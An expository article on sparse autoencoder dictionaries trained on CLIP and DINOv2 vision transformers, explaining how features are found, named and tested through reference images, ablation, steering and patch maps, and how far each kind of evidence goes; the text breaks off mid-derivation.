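# Concept features found in sparse dictionaries of CLIP and other vision transformers

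## Image encoders, their tokens and how a sparse dictionary is read

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into vectors, long lists of numbers that other programs use to classify the picture, search for similar ones or describe it. The numbers are useful for these tasks, but few of them have an obvious meaning. A sparse dictionary rewrites the vectors in units that people can sometimes interpret. Researchers train a second, much simpler network to express each vector as a sum of a few entries from a catalogue of tens of thousands, then look at which images activate each entry. Many entries respond to things that have names, such as a dog's nose, yellow flowers or the printed word MILK, but no one has managed to name what others respond to. Much of this work concerns two encoders, OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2.

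### From picture to tokens

DINOv2 and the versions of CLIP covered here are vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A vision transformer cuts an image into equal squares and processes them as a sequence, just as a language transformer processes the word-pieces in a sentence.

In CLIP ViT-B/16, B stands for the "Base" size and 16 for the side of a patch in pixels. The model divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 rows of 14 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels in three colours, or 768 numbers. A learned linear map converts these numbers into a vector called the patch token. The token's length is the width of the model, which happens to be 768 as well for the Base size and is 1,024 for the "Large" size. The network adds a learned position vector to the token because the later layers have no other record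 of the patch's position in the image.

The encoder adds a class token to the 196 patch tokens, for a total of 197. This token starts as the same learned vector for every image and gathers information from the patches as it passes through the network. At the end, it supplies the output, a summary of the whole image.

They pass through 12 layers, each with two steps. In the attention step every token receives a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. In the other step a small network, the MLP, processes each token by itself. Both steps add their output to the vector that is already there (the formula leaves out some rescaling):

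$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

This running sum is the residual stream, and most of the dictionaries discussed below describe its contents at one layer. After a few attention steps, a patch token no longer describes only its own patch. When a heatmap is laid over a photograph, a token shown over the sky can therefore carry information about the beach below it.

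Some encoders also have register tokens, which are extra learned vectors that don't correspond to any patch and give the network working space. One common version of DINOv2 has four register tokens, 256 patch tokens and a class token, or 261 in all. High-norm tokens are patch tokens whose vectors become unusually long, often on plain background. A feature active on a high-norm token may have little to do with the image patch at that position.

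### Training with captions and without

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder whose outputs lie in the same space. Each training step takes 32,768 image–text pairs, which allow over a billion pairings, and adjusts both encoders so that the outputs for true pairs point in similar directions and those for false pairs do not. To classify an image without further training, a user encodes "a photo of a hen" and similar phrases for the other classes, then picks the phrase whose encoding is closest to the image's.

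CLIP's training favours anything that helps to tell one caption from another, including objects, scenes, styles, places, holidays and the words on a sign. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP had learned to read text and geolocate images. CLIP compares only the class token with the caption, so a patch token has no training target of its own and affects the result only through what the class token later draws from it.

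DINOv2 uses no text at all. Captions only approximate what is in an image, as Oquab, Darcet and colleagues argued in *DINOv2* (2023), and detail at the level of pixels may never surface under that kind of supervision. Their alternative trains one copy of the network, the student, to match another copy, the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's own past weights. Scardecchia (2025), in *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images*, sets out the procedure, which DINOv2 inherits from its predecessor DINO. The training program cuts two large crops and several small ones from an image and distorts the colour and sharpness of each independently. The student receives all the crops, the teacher only the large ones, and the loss compares their class-token outputs on different crops:

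$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum p_{\text{teacher}} \log p_{\text{student}}$$

A close-up of an ear must therefore produce much the same output as the whole dog, and the distortions push the network to ignore changes that affect only style. DINOv2 adds a loss for patches. During training, some patches are hidden from the student, which must match the teacher's output at those positions. Patch tokens in DINOv2 therefore have their own training target and should hold more local detail than CLIP's.

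DINOv2 is trained without labels, but ImageNet influenced the choice of its training images. Oquab and colleagues assembled the 142 million images by searching a web collection of 1.2 billion for pictures that resembled those in several curated sets, including ImageNet. ImageNet is the standard collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 labelled classes, and nearly every study of vision dictionaries uses it.

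### Why directions and not neurons

Many researchers gave up on looking for meaning in single neurons because so many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. The standard example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars, which Anthropic (2023) cited when it applied dictionaries to a small language model. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each thing over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many things. In late 2026, researchers working on language models disputed how mixed neurons are. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one large model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to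 the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Dictionary studies start from a different unit, the direction. Their working assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a study of DINOv2, state formally. A vector $x$ of width $d$ satisfies the hypothesis if

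$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{c} f_j\, d_j$$

where the number of directions $c$ is much larger than $d$, any two directions $d_i$ and $d_j$ are nearly perpendicular, and no more than a small number $k$ of the coefficients $f_j$ differ from zero. The conditions depend on one another. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 exactly perpendicular directions but for vastly more that are nearly so. Near-perpendicular directions interfere with each other slightly, which does little harm as long as few are active at once.

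If all this holds, finding what a network represents means finding the right list of directions. But this is an assumption, and a dictionary returns a list of directions whether or not the assumption is true. Fel and colleagues adopt it only as a baseline, and their measurements fit it imperfectly.

### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for finding the directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with one layer in and one layer out. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, trained one that they call PatchSAE on all 197 tokens of CLIP ViT-B/16, at the eleventh of its 12 layers. With $x$ for the vector of one token, the encoder, the decoder and the loss are:

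$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_E (x - b_D) + b_E\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = b_D + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The encoder turns the token into a list of activations $f$, and ReLU replaces every negative one with zero. The decoder multiplies each direction $d_j$ by its activation, then adds the results and a constant vector $b_D$. In the loss, the first term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original, and the second penalizes total activation. A feature is one direction $d_j$ together with its activation $f_j$, and the dictionary is the whole set of directions. The expansion factor is the number of features divided by the width of the model. For PatchSAE it is 64, which gives 64 × 768 = 49,152 features.

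An example with invented numbers shows what happens to a single token. Suppose that the patch lies on a dog's nose. The encoder computes 49,152 activations, and ReLU sets all but four of them to zero. The survivors are a "dog's nose" feature at 2.0, a "black, white and brown dog" feature at 1.2, a "fur" feature at 0.5 and one without a name at 0.3. The decoder then forms

$$\hat{x} = b_D + 2.0\,d_{\text{nose}} + 1.2\,d_{\text{dog}} + 0.5\,d_{\text{fur}} + 0.3\,d_{?}$$

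where every $d$ is a list of 768 numbers. Say that the first entry of $b_D$ is 0.10 and the first entries of the four directions are 0.04, −0.03, 0.10 and 0.02. The first entry of the rebuilt vector is then 0.10 + 0.08 − 0.036 + 0.05 + 0.006 = 0.20. If the true value was 0.23, this entry adds 0.03², or 0.0009, to the first term of the loss, and the other 767 entries add their own errors. The second term is λ times 4.0, the sum of the activations. The names play no part in any of this. People attach them afterwards.

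L0 is the number of features active on one token, and four is low. There are several ways to keep L0 low. With ReLU, a penalty in the loss reduces the number of active features, which still varies from token to token. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, averaging $k$ per token, so a crowded patch can use more features than an empty one.

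L0 depends heavily on the experimenter's settings. For a dictionary of class tokens from the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, Lim and colleagues measured an L0 of about 29 with their usual penalty, 6 with a penalty ten times as strong and over 17,000 with none. L0 also depends on the tokens. On ViT-B/16, their dictionary for class tokens alone had an L0 of about 25, and the one for all tokens about 149. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports 300 to 700 active features on the patch tokens of CLIP ViT-B/32, against 20 to 50 on the tokens of the language model GPT-2. *Prisma* (2025), a paper by Joseph, Suresh and colleagues on their software, suggests this may be because this CLIP model divides an image into only about 50 patches, so each patch has to hold more information.

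At the other extreme, Fel and colleagues describe DINOv2 with 32,000 features and a $k$ of 8, and still recover over 88% of the variance in the activations. The list of features to read is much shorter, but it misses whatever is in the remaining variance. A low L0 also doesn't guarantee clean features. In *Prisma*, Joseph and colleagues still found mixed ones in TopK dictionaries with a $k$ of 64 or 128. Two training runs on the same activations can also produce different dictionaries.

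### Putting a name to a feature

To find out what a feature stands for, researchers run many images through the encoder and the dictionary and keep those that activate the feature most, called its reference images. A dictionary of class tokens gives one activation per image, so researchers can rank the images directly. With patch tokens, they must first combine 196 activations into one score. Lim and colleagues count the tokens on which the feature exceeds a small threshold. This favours images in which the concept covers a large area, so a feature for small objects may look like a feature for close-ups. Patch activations also show where in the image the feature is active, and PatchSAE displays them as a mask over the photograph.

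Labels help to sort the results. Label entropy measures how widely a feature's reference images are spread over the classes of a labelled set such as ImageNet:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on images of class $c$. If all the reference images are hens, $H$ is zero. If they spread evenly over ten classes, it is log 10, or about 2.3. A low value suggests a feature for one kind of object. A high value is harder to read, because a feature for the colour blue and a feature for nothing in particular both score high. Lim and colleagues found both sorts. Many features that were rarely and weakly active had high entropy and made no sense to them, while among the frequent and strongly active ones high entropy often went with a shared style.

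### What each kind of evidence can establish

Most claims about what features in vision dictionaries represent rest on someone looking at the reference images and judging what they have in common. This can show that a feature's strongest activations share something visible, but not which shared property the feature responds to. If every reference image shows a hen in a farmyard, the feature may respond to hens, to straw or to a certain reddish brown. Its weak activations, which are far more numerous, may reflect something else.

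Counting replaces chosen examples with statistics for every feature in the dictionary, such as how often it is active, its label entropy, or its footprint (how its activations are distributed over token positions across many images). This guards against cherry-picking and can reveal features no one would have thought to look for. However, the statistics are only as informative as the labels and positions used to compute them, and counting cannot separate things that always occur together.

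Perturbing an image can show what causes a feature to activate. An experimenter removes a hen from a farmyard photo, for example, or covers a printed word, and checks whether the activation changes. If it does, the edited part helped cause the activation, provided that the edit changed nothing else important.

Ablation tests whether the network uses a feature by setting the feature's activation to zero inside the model and measuring how the output changes. Lim and colleagues did this for ImageNet classification. CLIP's accuracy was 68.25% with its original activations and 64.82% with PatchSAE's reconstruction in their place. With every feature off, it dropped to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Switching off the features most often active for each class lowered accuracy sharply, whereas switching off the same number at random made little difference until the number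 grew large. The first group therefore carries information that the classification depends on. These ablation results should be compared with 64.82%, since the reconstruction alone lowers accuracy by over three points. Reconstruction can also improve performance, and in *Prisma*, Joseph and colleagues report layers where inserting it lowered the model's loss. Ablation doesn't test whether a feature is named correctly. Zeroing a "hen" feature that really responds to straw would also reduce accuracy on hens if CLIP uses straw to recognise them.

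A feature's proposed name needs to be tested separately. In label scoring, a person or a model uses the name to predict which new images will activate the feature, and the experimenter compares the predictions with the actual activations. A good score means that the name is useful for prediction on those images, so its value depends on which images are in the test. On a random assortment of photographs, for example, "animal" would score quite well as a name for a feature that responds only to hens.

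## Whole-image features: what inspection of class-token dictionaries found

The first dictionaries of vision transformers covered one vector per image, the class token. These dictionaries are the easiest to inspect, but a class-token feature has no location. If its reference images all show a terrier on a lawn, there is no mask to show whether the feature responds to the terrier or the lawn.

In early 2024 Hugo Fry trained one of these dictionaries on the residual stream of CLIP ViT-Large, using ImageNet images. Fry chose the class token to get features that concern the whole image, and a late layer to get abstract ones. The dictionary had 65,536 features (an expansion factor of 64), of which an average of 26 were active per image, and its reconstruction recovered 86% of the variance. About a million training vectors were enough, which surprised researchers who were using around a thousand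 times as many to train dictionaries on language models.

### Fry's gallery

Fry named each feature by looking at its 16 strongest reference images. Some names refer to ordinary objects and species, such as tennis, mushrooms, Border terriers and birds on branches. Even these features don't match ImageNet's classes exactly. One covers African animals in general. The dog features tend to mix breeds, so they have higher label entropy than features for other things, even though 118 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dogs.

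Other features concern what is happening in a scene. The reference images for one show animals eating other animals, and those for another show mothers with their young. The reference images for rain include rain gauges, which suggests the feature responds to the subject of rain as well as to the look of wet weather. Fry also found features for taxidermy and for museum exhibits. A stuffed fox looks much like a live one, so the taxidermy feature presumably depends on the pose or the surroundings.

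Several features group images by period or country. The reference images for World War I include a biplane and the ocean liner *Kronprinzessin Cecilie*, and another feature is for the 1950s. The reference images for France include the national football team's shirt and a Rafale fighter jet, and those for Turkey include a yellow school bus. Those for Italy include Italian writing and a photograph of a dog, watermarked with a web address ending in .it. Other features are for film and television, including Disney, Harry Potter and Doctor Who. One of the Doctor Who images shows a penguin in the long scarf that Tom Baker wore as the Doctor.

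ImageNet has no class for France, the 1950s or Doctor Who, so CLIP cannot have learned to group these pictures from ImageNet's labels. It more likely learned to do so from the captions in its training data, which can include the name of a country or a programme.

Captions are a less obvious source for the features that respond to image quality. Fry found one for pixelation and one for chromatic aberration, the coloured fringes that a lens can leave along edges. Another feature's reference images contain several identical animals or people. If its name is right, that feature represents a relation between things in the picture, regardless of what they are.

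For comparison, Fry collected the images that most strongly activated individual MLP neurons. Each neuron seemed to combine three or four unrelated things, and all were much harder to interpret than the dictionary's features. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast in a slightly different version of CLIP ViT-Large. One neuron responds to vehicles from scooters to planes, whereas the reference images for individual dictionary features show only red strawberries, only close-ups of koalas or only red fish.

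The gallery is a selection of Fry's favourite features from a very large dictionary, in which almost all features fire rarely and apparently at random. It shows that features with these reference images exist, but it can't show how common they are or what share of CLIP's representation they account for.

### Features of CLIP's output

*Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (Daujotas, 2024) used activations from one step later in the network: CLIP's pooled embedding, the single vector that the image encoder outputs. The CLIP model was larger and openly available, and its output has 1,280 dimensions. The dictionary, trained on 1.4 million ImageNet embeddings, had 163,840 features, but only about 58,000 ever became active. Together, these active features recovered 88% of the variance.

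Many of the features Daujotas found resemble Fry's. There are features for dog breeds, styles, times of day, emotions, political activity, nudity, and sickness and injury. Number is more prominent than in Fry's gallery, with one feature for two of something and another for three. Other features represent relationships between people, or the subject being held.

Many of the features with the strongest activations were about image borders, compression artefacts and tiny differences in light or shadow. Features for dogs, objects, backgrounds and styles ranked lower. A reader who had seen only a gallery of memorable features would get the opposite impression, and would probably guess that CLIP's output vector is mostly about subject matter.

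Daujotas also checked feature names without using reference images. Some image generators take a CLIP embedding as input, so they can turn a feature back into a picture. Daujotas took the embedding of a plain template image, added the feature at 7.5 times the largest activation it reached in the data, and gave the result to the generator Kandinsky 2.2. If the feature stands for "American robin", a robin should appear. A human rater judged that 88% of a random sample of 200 of these pictures clearly showed the intended change.

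Random sampling makes this figure stronger evidence than chosen examples would be. But the test shows only what the generator draws when the direction is present, and a feature that makes it draw robins could also be active on other red-breasted birds. The direction is also applied at a strength far outside the natural range. Even at that strength, some features barely changed the template, including ones for text and fine compression artefacts, so the method misses some of the features that dominate the top of the list.

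### Broad features and narrow ones

A feature for animals and a feature for Border terriers could both correctly describe the same picture, and a dictionary's training partly determines which it contains. In a second dictionary, trained on a more varied set of 5 million web images, Daujotas found several features for cats and several for patterns, each slightly different. Sparser dictionaries tended to have one generic feature for the subject instead, but their reconstructions were worse.

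Matryoshka dictionaries, called after the nested Russian dolls, are meant to hold both kinds in an orderly way. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, trained theirs on CLIP's pooled embeddings of about three million captioned web images. The main version has 6,144 features. For each image the training program builds several reconstructions, the first from the 64 strongest features, the next from a larger number and so on up to the whole dictionary. The loss adds up the errors:

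$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} \alpha_i \lVert x - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the reconstruction from the $k_i$ strongest features, and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. Because the 64 strongest features have to give a passable reconstruction by themselves, they should capture the broad content of the image, and the weaker ones should fill in detail.

To test for a hierarchy, Zaigrajew and colleagues reconstructed ImageNet embeddings from more and more features, added in order of activation. The Matryoshka reconstruction kept improving as they added features. Ordinary TopK dictionaries, trained with $k=32$ or $k=64$, stopped improving soon after the number of features reached $k$, although the $k=32$ dictionary was slightly better with only a handful of features.

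This is good evidence that the strongest features account for most of the vector and that the weaker ones add useful information. It is weaker evidence that stronger features represent broader concepts, since the strongest feature for a close-up of a terrier might well be the one for terriers. Features are also ranked separately for each image, so a "grass" feature can be among the first 64 for a meadow and among the last for a portrait.

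The features in this dictionary range from colours and textures to lights in darkness, groups of three, Germany and Ireland. Captions provide further support for the "smile" label, because CLIP's two encoders share an output space and text can activate the feature too. The captions that activate it most strongly include "portrait of a smiling boy" and one about a footballer who was "all smiles" after signing a contract, which suggests that the feature responds to smiling rather than to white teeth or close-up portraits. This check may work for only a few features, however. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes the dictionaries of such shared spaces as made up of concepts that belong to images or to text, with links between the two.

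Pach and colleagues used a different kind of Matryoshka dictionary, with fixed levels. The first 3 features must reconstruct the input as well as they can by themselves, as must the first 16, the first 69, the first 359 and all 1,536. They chose these numbers to match the tree of life in iNaturalist, a large collection of photographs of plants, animals and fungi labelled by species. The tree has 3 kingdoms, and the later numbers follow from its phyla, classes, orders and families. If the dictionary had learned the same hierarchy, the first features would separate kingdoms and the last ones would separate families.

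To see whether it had, they took the 16 strongest images for each feature and, for every pair of images, found the lowest group in the tree that contains both species. A kingdom counts as depth 1, a phylum as 2, a class as 3, an order as 4 and a family as 5. Two beetles from different families share the order of beetles, so they score 4. A beetle and a butterfly share only the class of insects, so they score 3. A beetle and a hen share only the animal kingdom, so they score 1. The feature's depth is the average over all pairs.

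| Level | Features up to this level | Matching rank | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Kingdom | 3.33 |
| 2 | 16 | Phylum | 2.92 |
| 3 | 69 | Class | 3.85 |
| 4 | 359 | Order | 3.86 |
| 5 | 1,536 | Family | 4.06 |

Depth tends to increase with level, and a separate score of how similar each feature's images are rises steadily, from an average of 0.06 at the first level to 0.24 at the last. But the levels match the tree only loosely. Average depth differs by little more than one rank between the shallowest level and the deepest, whereas a close match would give a difference of nearly four. The first level is also deeper on average than the second, when it should be shallower, but it has only three features, so this could easily be due to chance.

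The figure of 3.33 is also odd because features that are supposed to be as broad as kingdoms have reference images that mostly belong to a single class. The method may explain this. A feature for plants could be active on every plant in the collection but most active on 16 orchids, and the reference images would then make a broad feature look narrow. The abstract of an early version of the paper said that the hierarchy aligned well with the taxonomy. Pach and colleagues left the taxonomy out of the published abstract, and the numbers support the more cautious wording.

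Pach and colleagues also used reference images to argue that features rarely duplicate one another. They compared the 16 strongest ImageNet images for every pair of features in a dictionary of 12,288. Of about 75 million pairs, 16,000 shared at least one image, which is about what chance would produce. Two random sets of 16 images drawn from 1.28 million share an image about once in 5,000 tries, which would give roughly 15,000 such pairs. Two features for koalas could also have entirely separate reference images, since ImageNet has about 1,300 pictures per class. The 20 pairs that shared more than half of their images are certainly not due to chance, and those features are probably near-duplicates.

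### Do the reference images share what the name says?

Images that share a subject usually share other properties too. Photographs from World War I are also faded, grainy and colourless, and the feature might respond to any of these properties. Fry's Harry Potter feature has many bridges among its reference images. Fry attributed this to the choice of classes in ImageNet, but someone who had never heard of Harry Potter might have named the feature after the bridges.

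The images that look out of place in a gallery help somewhat in working out what its images share. Footballers in French shirts could belong together for many reasons, but the dog with the .it watermark seems to have little in common with the other Italian pictures apart from the web address. Similarly, there are few other explanations for why the penguin in the scarf appears with scenes from Doctor Who. This argument is weakened because Fry was already looking for something Italian or something from Doctor Who when he noticed these details, and most photographs contain enough detail for such a search to find something.

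Fry answered the objection with feature visualisation. A program starts from an image with no particular content and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to make the feature more active. No photograph is involved, so whatever appears must come from the network and the dictionary. Fry did this for the features named tennis, Border terrier, mushrooms and birds on branches. The tennis image contained rackets, balls, a wristband and the letters ATP, which stand for the Association of Tennis Professionals.

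The letters are the most convincing part, because there would be no reason for the initials of a tennis organisation to appear if the feature responded only to people in white on a flat green surface. They also suggest that the feature includes professional tennis as an institution as well as the look of the game. But all four features stand for concrete things that are easy to draw. Fry published no such image for the 1950s or for France, where the doubt is greater, and found the method too sensitive to its settings and too computationally demanding to apply to the whole dictionary. The method is also designed to find what activates a feature most strongly, so it doesn't show what else can activate it moderately.

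None of this rules out cherry-picking, since Fry chose which features to visualise. A game on the accompanying website comes closer to ruling it out. The game shows the player the features that are active on a hidden image, and the player has to guess what the image is. The image determines which features appear, so Fry could not select the good ones. One early reader thought this was the only result in the work that could not be accused of cherry-picking, and Fry agreed that it deserved more emphasis.

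The game has two gaps as evidence. Fry reported no scores, so we don't know how often players succeed or how much worse they would do with the features of a different image. Players can also win without knowing what any feature stands for. If a feature responds to straw but its reference images all show farmyard hens, a player whose hidden picture is another farmyard hen will guess "hen" and be right. The game is a useful test of whether the features together identify the kind of picture, but it may not reveal that a feature has been named wrongly.

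Reference images, visualisations and the template pictures all show what activates a feature strongly. A feature active on 1% of ImageNet is active on about 13,000 pictures, and the 16 shown in a gallery are unlikely to be typical. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that the very highest activations in their dictionary often came from pictures that show almost nothing but a single concept. In more crowded pictures, most of the active features have lower activations. On an average ImageNet picture, about 17% of the features in their main dictionary are active, which is more than 1,000 features.

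Opinions differ on what weak activations mean. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute them to the needs of reconstruction: a feature is weakly active because adding a little of its direction reduces the error, whether or not the picture is related to the feature's name. Daujotas's second dictionary gives some support to the opposite view, that the activation measures how much of the concept is present. Turning down a fog feature thinned the fog in the generated picture, and turning down an animal feature shrank the animal until it vanished. But Daujotas started with high activations and lowered them by hand, so the experiment doesn't show that photographs on which the fog feature is naturally weak contain a little fog. Testing that would require looking at photographs from the whole range of activations, including the lowest.

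## Local features: what inspection of patch dictionaries found

A dictionary trained on patch tokens gives each feature a set of reference images and a map of where in each image the feature is active. In a picture of a terrier on a lawn, the map can show whether the feature is active on the dog or on the grass. Patches also provide more training data, since CLIP ViT-B/16 produces 196 patch tokens for every class token.

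### From patches to pictures and classes

PatchSAE describes the eleventh layer of CLIP ViT-B/16. To rank pictures and compare classes, Lim and colleagues count the tokens on which each of its features is active. If $h_{ij}$ is a feature's activation on token $j$ of image $i$, the feature's value for the whole image is

$$a_i = \sum_j \mathbf{1}(h_{ij} > \tau)$$

where each token adds 1 if the activation exceeds the threshold $\tau$, which they set to 0.2, and 0 otherwise. The value for a class is the sum of $a_i$ over all images with that label. A hen feature that exceeds the threshold on 40 tokens of one hen picture, on 25 of another and on none of a third has a class-level value of 65 for these three pictures.

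Counting active patches ignores how far each activation exceeds the threshold. If a feature reaches 5.0 on 3 patches of one photograph and 0.3 on 40 patches of another, the second photograph ranks far higher by count, but the first ranks higher by average activation because its activations add up to 15 rather than 12. The paper's text describes ranking by count while a figure caption describes ranking by average activation, so it is unclear which kind of picture ranks higher in the published galleries.

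### Which features were readable

Lim and colleagues plotted every feature in the dictionary by the share of images on which it is active and its average activation on those images, both on logarithmic scales. Most features fall into two large clusters, one of rare, weak features and one of frequent, strong ones, with a small third cluster near the centre. They found more interpretable features in the frequent, strong cluster, but don't report how many features in either cluster a person could name. The plot can therefore help locate interpretable features, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much of the dictionary is interpretable.

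A class-token dictionary for the same model produced the same two large clusters, but its frequent, strong cluster was less dense. Part of the difference may arise because a dictionary covering all tokens gives each feature 197 chances to be active on each image, so it does not by itself show that patches yield more meaningful features. A feature that fired at random on one token in 10,000 would be active on about 2% of images with all tokens, but on only 0.01% with the class token alone.

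The colour of each point shows the feature's label entropy. Say that 60% of a feature's activation on its reference images falls on hens, 20% on cocks and 20% on partridges. Then

$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.95$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Since $e^{0.95}$ is about 2.6, the feature is as spread out as one that divides its activation evenly among 2.6 classes. Among the readable features, low entropy tended to go with a specific class and high entropy with a shared style.

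Entropy treats all classes as equally different. A feature whose 16 reference images show 16 breeds of dog has the same entropy (ln 16, or 2.77) as one whose 16 images show unrelated blue things from different classes, if the images activate each feature equally. To separate such cases, Lim and colleagues also calculate the standard deviation of the labels, which helps because many related classes have nearby numbers in ImageNet. The 118 dog classes are numbered consecutively, so breeds picked at random have a standard deviation of about 34, against about 290 for classes picked from the whole list. The numbering is only a rough guide to similarity. Birds occupy three separate blocks, with reptiles, spiders and crabs among the animals in between, so a feature for birds would have a higher standard deviation than an equally good feature for dogs.

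### What the maps add

Lim and colleagues compared two pictures labeled "hen" that differ in style and background. They looked at the ten most active features for each picture and chose three they could interpret. One was active on both pictures, and its map covered the hen each time. The other two, which they named "yellow" and "net", were each active on only one of the pictures.

The maps make it unlikely that the shared feature responds to the hen's surroundings, but they can't show whether it responds to hens or to brown feathers, which occupy the same patches. Since the three features chosen were interpretable ones, we also don't know how many of the others in the two top-ten lists made sense.

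Attention moves information between patches, so a map may also miss the part of the image that activated the feature. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) raises a related objection to the usual practice of showing the images or tokens that activate a feature most. This practice works when a feature is spatially localised, but it may fail when the feature depends on other parts of the image.

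Pictures from other collections can partly check the feature names. Lim and colleagues trained PatchSAE only on ImageNet, then ran it on photographs of flowers, pets, food and assorted objects. A feature they had named for Christmas again responded to Christmas objects and styles. A feature for hockey or skating was weak on flowers and pets, where its top pictures had no clear connection with either sport. It was stronger on the food photographs, where its top pictures included one with a hockey game in the background and one of a game character on roller skates. These two pictures are better evidence for the name than more ImageNet pictures of skaters would be, because nobody assembled the food collection with hockey in mind.

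Lim and colleagues also used the class-level values to test whether CLIP needs new features when it learns a new task. They compared CLIP before and after adaptation with MaPLe, a method that adds a few learned tokens and leaves the network's weights unchanged. On flower photographs, accuracy for the species used in adaptation rose from 56% to 88%. On average, about 11 features per species were among the most active both before and after adaptation, and only 0.01 per species newly became highly active. Apparently, CLIP already had features for much of what distinguishes the flowers, and adaptation changed how it linked them to species. Satellite photographs were the main exception: about 7 features per class stayed highly active and 4 newly became so. All these figures come from a dictionary of unadapted CLIP, so they don't cover any direction that might exist only after adaptation.

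### CLIP and DINOv2 compared

In 2025 a team at Ohio State University trained patch dictionaries for both CLIP and DINOv2, again on ImageNet and at the eleventh layer, with 24,576 features each. Some of the CLIP features concern countries, like several in Fry's gallery of class-token features. One responds to symbols of the United States, including a portrait of George Washington, but not to a portrait of Louis XIV of France. Another responds strongly to the Brandenburg Gate and other German symbols, but not to the Belgian flag, which has the same three colours as the German flag.

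The pictures that do not activate these features are especially useful for ruling out other explanations. A feature for old portraits should also respond to the French king, and a feature for black, red and yellow should also respond to the Belgian flag. More pictures of American presidents could not have ruled out a feature for old portraits.

Another CLIP feature activates on car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. In DINOv2, the team found several features that responded to visual aspects of accidents, such as crumpled metal in photographs, but none that covered both photographs and cartoons. They suggest that this difference comes from CLIP's captions, which can call both a photographed wreck and a drawn one an accident. DINOv2's training provides no such link between pictures that look different.

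This explanation fits how the two models learn, but failing to find a feature is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. The directions in a dictionary depend on its size and sparsity penalty, and the team chose the penalty by inspecting the resulting features. A different dictionary of DINOv2 might include a feature for accidents. DINOv2 could also represent accidents through a combination of features, none of which would look like an accident feature in a gallery.

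The team also tested some of the feature names by suppressing features inside the model. For CLIP, they used bird photographs and a simple classifier that identifies 200 species from the class token with 79.9% accuracy. They selected a patch of plumage, found which features were active there, turned one down and checked the new prediction.

| Suppressed feature | Prediction before | Prediction after |
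|---|---|---|
| Blue feathers | Blue jay | Clark's nutcracker |
| Yellow feathers | Tropical kingbird | Gray kingbird |
| Black necklace | Canada warbler | Wilson's warbler |
| Red feathers | Purple finch | Field sparrow |

In each case the newly predicted species resembles the old one but lacks the suppressed property. The jay is a particularly good example because Clark's nutcracker belongs to the same family but is grey, black and white. If the feature had represented jays and their relatives, suppressing it should have moved the prediction to another family.

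For DINOv2, the team trained a classifier to label every patch of a scene. When they suppressed a feature for sand, the classifier relabelled the sand patches as "earth, ground" or "water". When they suppressed a feature for beds, it still labelled the pillows correctly but labelled the bedspread as a table. Suppressing a feature they called "car-like" removed the label from a van as well as from the cars, so the feature stands for something broader than cars. Although they suppressed each feature on every patch of the image, the labels of other objects changed little. If a feature had also carried information about the rest of the scene, suppressing it should have caused more widespread errors.

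These tests go beyond inspection because they could have failed. But the team chose the examples and gave no success rate over a random sample of features, and the tests show only that the suppressed direction matters for these predictions. Readers can repeat the procedure on other pictures in an online demonstration, which offers some protection against selective reporting.

### Maps with holes in them

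A map often covers only part of the object that the feature is supposed to represent. A feature for ceilings may be inactive on patches in the middle of a ceiling, where the dictionary uses other features instead. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, call such features fragmented and attribute the problem partly to the loss. For an image with $n$ patches, the usual loss is

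$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f_i \rVert_1 \Big)$$

Each term in the loss depends on a single patch, so shuffling the patch tokens together with their activations doesn't change the total. If two features account for grass equally well, the loss is the same whether one covers the left half of a lawn and the other the right half, or the two alternate in a checkerboard pattern.

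The same point has a statistical form. One can read the sparsity penalty as a prior, a statement of which activations are likely before seeing any data. A sum of penalties then becomes a product of probabilities:

$$p(f_1, \dots, f_n) \propto \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_i \lVert f_i \rVert_1\Big) = \prod_i \exp\big(-\lambda \lVert f_i \rVert_1\big)$$

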